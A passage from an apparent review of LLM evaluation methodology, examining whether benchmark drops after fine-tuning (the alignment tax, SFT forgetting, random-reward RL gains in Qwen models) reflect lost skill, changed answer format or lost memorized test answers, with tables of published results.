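Debiasing appears to work very well on the leaked questions, but it lowers the score on the others by 12 points. Across both models and both tests in the study, debiasing and unlearning lowered scores on unleaked questions by 6 to 18 points. A tester who doesn't know which questions leaked has to apply the correction to all of them, and if only a tenth leaked, the debiased score is much further from the true score than the original score is.

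Unlearning estimates the score on the half-leaked test almost exactly, but only because two errors of about nine points cancel out. Hou and colleagues criticize earlier evaluations for allowing this kind of cancellation. They estimate the chance that a model solves each question, take the absolute difference from the clean model's chance, and then average those differences. They also group questions by how often the clean model solves them, because otherwise a method could look good by making a weak model fail everything. By this measure, earlier methods restored much less than their average scores had suggested. The risk in a before-and-after comparison is that the errors cancel in the base model but not in the tuned one.

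### Practice on the test's task

A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt compared 56 pre-trained models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). For the same amount of computing, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The difference between old and new models nearly disappeared.

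To check this explanation, the researchers gave task training to only some of the older models, which created a similar gap. Giving it to all of them closed the gap. The researchers also changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no clear advantage when scored by the probabilities of the full answers, but had a large advantage when the options had letters, as in MMLU. Memorized test questions would not easily explain why the advantage depended on the format, and the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests.

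Fine-tuning can weaken the effect of this kind of practice or add to it. A safety-tuned model may lose points because it is less practised at choosing a letter, while a model tuned on maths solutions may gain enough from practice to hide a loss. Giving the base and tuned models the same task training before scoring them removes much of this difference. If the tuned model still scores lower, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. If the gap closes, the result is harder to interpret, because the extra training may also have restored a skill that fine-tuning had damaged.

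Giving models equal training doesn't remove memorized answers. Earlier experiments showed that tuning on a benchmark's own training questions can restore or impair a model's recall of those answers. Task data from other sources may be safer and can still work, since training on MMLU-style questions also closed the gap on ARC and HellaSwag.

The choice of data also affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which 1,000 examples they used. They propose RL on a single solved example, followed by RL on the test questions, where the reward goes to whichever answer the model gives most often. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher than the original on average. After this training,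 the gap nearly vanished, although DeepSeek's distilled model kept an advantage.

That result doesn't show that the original model already had all the skill. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions from memory, and rewarding its most frequent answer could reinforce memorized answers. Wang and Heckel held back half the questions to check for overfitting, but the model may have memorized both halves in pre-training. They saw a similar pattern in Llama models, so memorization probably isn't the whole explanation.

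### Choosing a method and checking the result

| What the tester has | Possible method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Reword the questions | Misses most of the inflation |
| Written answers and a temperature setting | Compare temperatures 0 and 1 | Also disrupts real working |
| Control over token probabilities | RailCap | May interrupt correct working |
| Weights and a cleaner earlier version | Neuron patching or DeconIEP | Can remove real differences in skill |
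| The means to repeat the contaminated training | Debiasing or unlearning | Lowers scores on unleaked questions; tested only on multiple choice |
| Weights and suitable task data | Equal task training | Corrects for practice, not memorization |

The methods in the two rows before the last can't be used on most public base models, because developers rarely release a clean earlier version or five repeats of the same training. The corrections were also validated in an easier setting than the usual one. Zhu, Chai, Sun and their colleagues all leaked the questions during fine-tuning, so the model had memorized them recently and a clean version was easy to train for comparison. Nobody has shown that these corrections work as well on answers a large model memorized in pre-training.

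A tester can at least measure the correction's side effects by applying it to an unexposed test. Suppose the correction lowers the base model from 78% to 66% and the tuned model from 70% to 64%, and lowers both by five points on the unexposed test. Adding those five points back gives 71% for the base model and 69% for the tuned model, so about six points of the original eight-point drop would come from lost answers and two from lost skill. But the side effect may differ by several points between the two tests or the two models, so the split between six and two is only a guess, though the result still gives some reason to doubt that the whole drop was lost skill.

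## Published reports of forgetting and alignment tax, checked for memorization

None of the published drops below demonstrates that a large model lost memorized answers while keeping its skill. The cause of most drops remains undecided because they were measured only on public tests.

| Case | Reported change | Evidence on memorization | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Lower scores in reading comprehension and translation | Training data held the passages, but apparently not the questions and answers | Undecided between skill and style; lost answers unlikely |
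| OpenLLaMA-3B after preference training | Lower scores in reading comprehension and translation | None, though its training data is public | Undecided |
| Gemma-7B after chat tuning | 19.4-point fall on GSM8K | 17.4-point fall on new questions | Undecided between skill and format; lost answers explain little |
| Qwen-2-7B after tuning on maths solutions | 6.5-point fall on MATH | Many word matches, mostly false alarms according to the developer | Undecided |
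| Qwen3 models after chat tuning | Falls of 9.6, 8.2 and 0 points on MATH-500 | Base models could complete many of the questions | Undecided; the closest to lost answers |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT at a high learning rate | Large falls across a public test suite | Some tests probably leaked, but most of the fall lies where recall matters little | Undecided between skill and style; lost answers explain little |
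| Seven models tuned on legal or medical data | Falls in many abilities | Includes one newer maths test and some reworded questions | Undecided |

### The first reports of an alignment tax

The best-known early report concerns InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 in 2022. OpenAI trained it first on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but it scored lower on several public tests, including a French-to-English translation test and SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage. OpenAI called the loss an alignment tax and removed much of it by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the RLHF stage.

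OpenAI had already searched GPT-3's training data for test material. The search flagged more than 90% of the examples in SQuAD and DROP, but in every match OpenAI inspected, the training data contained only the passage, without the question and answer. Having seen the passage should help little, since the prompt includes it. The search also flagged about a quarter of a German–English translation test, but the matches OpenAI inspected were sentences without their translations. OpenAI didn't inspect every match, and InstructGPT's translation drop was on a French test, not the German one. Still, forgetting memorized answers probably doesn't explain most of the alignment tax. InstructGPT may have lost skill or answered in a style that scored badly.

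In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for the tax in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They first tuned it on chatbot conversations. Then, in repeated rounds, they sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so the direction of that change depended on when training stopped.

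Part of the loss could come from a change in answer style. Lin and colleagues scored reading comprehension by F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model gives. A correct two-word answer scores 100%, but the same two words in a 12-word sentence score 29%. Preference training often makes answers longer. The scores can't separate this effect from lost skill or lost memorized answers, but anyone can search OpenLLaMA's public pre-training data for the test questions.

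Among the early chat models, only Gemma-7B's chat version has scores on a matching set of new questions. It lost nearly as much on GSM1k as on GSM8K, as the third check showed, so forgotten answers can explain little of its drop. The GSM8K drop that Kim and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has no such comparison, so its cause is still unclear. Scoring the base and Instruct versions on GSM8K templates with new numbers would be an easy first test.

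### Qwen-2-7B after training on maths solutions

In *Synthesis by Design*, Qwen-2-7B's score on MATH fell from 46.2% to 39.7% after fine-tuning, and the loss of memorized test answers seems a plausible explanation. The researchers turned solutions from the MATH and GSM8K training sets into Python code, altered the code to make harder problems, and fine-tuned the model on 39,000 of them. Its GSM8K score rose from 67.6% to 78.0%.

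They attributed the 6.5-point drop on MATH to forgotten knowledge, and argued that the larger share of questions that went from right to wrong, 9.1%, supported this. But that share can never be smaller than the drop, whatever the cause of the losses. The 2.6-point difference is the share of questions that went from wrong to right.

The paper prints one question that the base model answered correctly and the tuned model got wrong. The problem is to find f(5), given that f(x + y) = f(x)f(y) and f(2) = 9. The base model identified the function as exponential, derived f(x) = 3ˣ and answered 243. The tuned model correctly found f(4) = 81, but then divided it by f(2), mislabeled the result, which is f(2), as f(3), and answered 81. This is a mathematical mistake, so the scoring program wasn't at fault. But the base model's solution could have come from skill or from memory, and one example can't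 show what happened on the other questions the tuned model lost.

The researchers also tuned Qwen-2-7B on five other collections of maths solutions, using 39,000 examples from each:

| Tuning data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 46.2% |
| The researchers' own | 78.0% | 39.7% |
| MAmmoTH | 74.7% | 40.8% |
| MathScale | 64.4% | 39.2% |
| MathCoder | 61.9% | 31.2% |
| MetaMath | 69.8% | 27.7% |
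| Math-Shepherd | 44.7% | 23.9% |

The model had the same memorized answers at the start of every run, yet its drop on MATH ranged from 5 to 22 points. Fine-tuning on Math-Shepherd also lowered its GSM8K score by 23 points. The developer searched the model's training data and found almost no GSM8K questions, so a change of format or a loss of skill probably caused much of the drop, at least with Math-Shepherd.

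*Synthesis by Design* does not test for leaked questions. Qwen2's developer did, and the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) counts a test question as contaminated if it shares 13 consecutive tokens with the training data. This rule flagged 31.7% of MATH and 0.7% of GSM8K. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 52.9% on all of MATH and 57.6% on the unflagged questions, which implies a score of only about 43% on the flagged ones. Memorization should have made the score on the flagged questions higher, not lower. The report concludes that most of the flags are false alarms caused by common mathematical expressions.

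That is probably right about the flags, but it doesn't show that Qwen-2-7B had memorized nothing. Longer questions have more chances to match and may also be harder, which would hide any benefit from recall. The search misses reworded copies, and the scores come from the Instruct version, not the base model used in the fine-tuning experiment. The next generation, Qwen2.5, had clearly memorized much of MATH-500, but that is only a reason to suspect that Qwen-2-7B had too. A completion test on Qwen-2-7B would show whether it had. If so, scoring the base and fine-tuned models on MATH problems with changed numbers would show whether forgetting memorized answers caused the drop.

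### When random rewards raise a score

Fine-tuning can also raise a score without teaching the model anything about the task. Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that RL improved Qwen2.5-Math models' scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or wrong. Wu and colleagues suspected that this training brought out memorized answers.

They repeated the experiment using GRPO with several kinds of reward. One rewarded correct answers, another was assigned by coin toss, a third rewarded only wrong answers, and a fourth rewarded answers that matched a wrong answer the model gave often. Training with the coin-toss reward or the reward for common wrong answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but it did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or lowered its score.

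If Qwen improved because it was good at maths, the same rewards should also work on problems it had never seen. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps, and called the collection RandomCalculation. One five-step problem is

45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which comes to about 8,586.0004. The model would almost never get every decimal right, so the researchers gave partial credit:

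reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

where a is the model's answer and b the correct one. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) An answer that is off by 0.5 on the problem above earns about 0.75.

They trained the models on 700 problems of a given length and tested them on another 300. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards and rewards for popular wrong answers produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, but these gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

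Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to clipping in GRPO, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, an update stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 50% once it reaches 60%. A token that starts at 85% would reach the limit only at 102%, which is impossible, so clipping never stops its probability from rising. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but Wu and colleagues argue that clipping makes the overall effect favor tokens that were already likely. The model gave high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, as it would if it had memorized them.

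#### Reasons to doubt that recall explains everything

Much of the gain on MATH-500 was a recovery from a bad prompt. As the first check showed, the chat template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by more than 20 points before training, and Wu and colleagues note that the trained model mostly just caught up with its original score without the template. Judging by their tables, the template seems to harm more than recall. Averaged over 16 samples, it lowered the score by a relative 29% on MATH-500, 22% on Minerva Math and 39% on LiveMathBench. The model could complete almost no questions from Minerva Math or LiveMathBench, so recovering from the template should raise scores there too.

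RandomCalculation is also a poor variant of MATH-500 because it tests long decimal arithmetic rather than competition maths. The researchers changed the training problems and the reward as well as the test. A fairer comparison would test the model trained with random rewards on new competition problems.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, came close to doing this with a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that Shao and colleagues had trained on misleading rewards. The model improved greatly on MATH-500 but only slightly on LiveMathBench. It improved on the same LiveMathBench questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests that it had learned a better answer format. On MATH-500, training on wrong rewards made the reference answers more probable but the text as a whole less probable. In Llama and OLMo models, both became less probable.

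Yan and colleagues then traced the model's new correct answers mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken the effect by changing the activity of particular units. This is good evidence that those units help produce the new answers, but weaker evidence that the answers come from memory. The researchers treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion. Minerva Math was also one of the two tests with the largest gains, although the model could complete almost none of its questions.

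Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can work without any leak. They found gains in Llama and QwQ models as well, and concluded that clipping doesn't explain them. In their account, a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. Their experiments mostly use MATH-500, though, and QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen, so the Llama result is more useful. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards don't reliably help and attributed the reported gains to faults in training and evaluation.

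The strongest reply uses problems that no model can have memorized. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used generated maths problems to compare OLMo-2-7B at the end of its main pre-training with a later version trained on another 5 billion tokens of more selective data. Both versions learned from the same answers and random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the earlier version wrote the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version wrote them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version 13.7. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this difference, because both versions learned from the same mistakes.

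Results varied widely between runs. The later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain in that group was 4.5 points. Reporting only that run would greatly exaggerate the effect.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. A later saved version still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. The model can't have learned or recalled solutions from meaningless questions, so the training must have changed how it used skills it already had. Yan and colleagues had found no sign of memorized test questions in OLMo-2-7B, which makes it a good model for this test.

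Recall may still account for part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, since OLMo's improvement shows only that random rewards can work in another way. Nobody has measured how much of the gain came from recall and how much from a better answer format. If later tuning reversed the gain, the drop would be just as hard to interpret, because the model might have lost access to memorized answers or gone back to answering badly in the chat template.

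### Qwen3 models that stopped completing the questions

In their appendix, Wu and colleagues report a comparison that bears more directly on forgetting. They gave the completion test to three Qwen3 base models and the chat models made from them, and scored all six on the full questions. In the table, "completed" means the model exactly reproduced the rest of a question after seeing 60% of it, and each arrow runs from the base model to the tuned one.

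| Model size | MATH-500 completed | MATH-500 score | AMC completed | AMC score | Minerva Math score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 21.8% → 5.2% | 68.0% → 58.4% | 33.7% → 0% | 38.6% → 48.2% | 10.3% → 8.8% |
| 8 billion | 32.0% → 5.8% | 70.8% → 62.6% | 41.0% → 0% | 42.2% → 49.4% | 11.0% → 12.5% |
| 14 billion | 43.6% → 7.4% | 74.0% → 74.0% | 48.2% → 0% | 54.2% → 54.2% | 8.5% → 14.0% |

The table doesn't show that losing memorized text lowers scores. The two smaller models seem to fit the lost-answer explanation, since their MATH-500 scores fell by eight to ten points while their scores on Minerva Math, which the base models could hardly complete, barely changed. But the base models could also complete many AMC questions, and no AMC score fell even though tuning removed that ability entirely. The 14-billion-parameter model lost the most ability to complete MATH-500 questions and had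 no drop in score, perhaps partly because a larger model can solve more problems without recall.

The conditions were also unfair to the chat models. These scores come from a single greedy run without the chat template and with a length limit that may be too short for models that reason at length. Minerva Math scores are so low that they have little room to fall, and AMC has only 83 questions. A chat model may also fail to complete a text that it still has memorized.

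The Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair shows that the completion test can mislead on its own. When Wu and colleagues gave the models 60% of each MATH-500 question, the share of correct answers fell from 53.6% to 31.8% after tuning. But accuracy rose from 72.2% to 83.6% on the full questions, and from 14.7% to 21.0% on Minerva Math. The tuned model had therefore probably become better at maths while relying less on recall, or at least showing less of it.

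### Does supervised fine-tuning forget more?

Researchers disagree about whether SFT causes more forgetting than training a model on its own answers. SFT is "off-policy" because the example answers come from another source. RL is "on-policy", meaning the model learns from answers it has just written. Several recent papers argue that on-policy training protects older abilities.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the difference comes from the training settings. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and compared two SFT runs. The run with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch (the number of examples per update) scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, which is one question on the 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a setup in which an earlier study had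 found severe forgetting. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO on MMLU and lost almost nothing elsewhere.

They then compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that also learns from example answers. The model writes its own answer, and a slowly updated copy of the model, which can see the example answer, serves as the teacher. At each token, training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. For each method, Joshi and colleagues chose the settings with the highest value of

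gain on the new task − average drop on older abilities.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points:

| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT did about as well as SDFT on the first two tasks, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam. Choosing settings only for the new task would have raised SFT's chemistry score by 2.2 points but lowered its score on earlier abilities by 7.1 more points. These results may also be relevant to the Qwen-2-7B case, where the researchers chose each learning rate from only three values.

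#### Whether memorized answers could distort the comparison

The main experiments measure older abilities in nine categories, all based on public tests. The paper's main text describes no check for memorized answers, and there is reason to suspect memorization. Qwen2.5-7B could complete the text of a fifth of the MATH-500 questions, and the *Qwen2 Technical Report* flagged 75% of HumanEval as appearing in the previous generation's training data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) found so much overlap with HumanEval, MBPP and MMLU that Meta couldn't estimate how much it had raised the scores. On MATH, Meta found no gain from overlap.

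A method that disturbs memorized answers less will score better on such tests, even if it preserves no more skill. But the pattern of losses suggests that this effect is small here. Most of the drop came from tests of code, maths, instruction following and responses to harmful requests, where the model has to write its answer. The multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, changed much less. Instruction-following and refusal tests score the model's behaviour and have no fixed answer to recite, so forgotten answers could matter mainly in code and maths.

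Code and maths make up two of the nine categories, so both scores would have to fall by 4.5 points for lost answers there to lower the overall average by one point. A difference of 9.27 points would require both to fall by about 42, which is hardly plausible. Even SDFT's 4.5-point advantage on the bar exam would require extra falls of about 20 points in both. Memorization could change a close ranking between two methods, but it is very unlikely to explain why the learning rate matters so much.

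The drop may not be a loss of skill. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities with multiple-choice questions, to see whether the model still has knowledge that it fails to express. Repeating the maths questions with changed numbers would also check whether the model has lost memorized answers.

### Broad test suites

*CapTrack* covers more abilities and larger models. It tuned seven models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and scored them on material from 28 public benchmarks. All seven were already instruction-tuned, so their instruction-tuning data may have included test questions, as may their pre-training data.

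SFT on 60,000 examples caused the largest losses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two given answers, caused smaller losses and sometimes restored abilities lost during SFT. This suggests that SFT had hidden some abilities rather than erased them, although the preference data could also have retaught them.

Memorized answers can't explain every change in *CapTrack*. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4% and a measure of how much it writes fell by 4.3%. A model doesn't memorize answer length from a test, so forgotten test answers can't explain that last drop. On GSM8K, MATH or MMLU, however, SFT could look worse than DPO partly because it disrupts more memorized answers.

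The suite already has some of the tests needed to check for memorization. It includes reworded versions of GSM8K and MMLU, although a model can often recognize a reworded question, and LiveMathBench, whose newer problems are a better comparison for the older maths tests. The overall results average GSM8K and LiveMathBench into the same category, which hides any difference between their drops. Comparing the two drops for each model and tuning method would give a first estimate of how many memorized answers were lost in models of up to 80 billion parameters. For programming, the suite relies on HumanEval and MBPP, so a similar check would need newer problems, such as those in LiveCodeBench.
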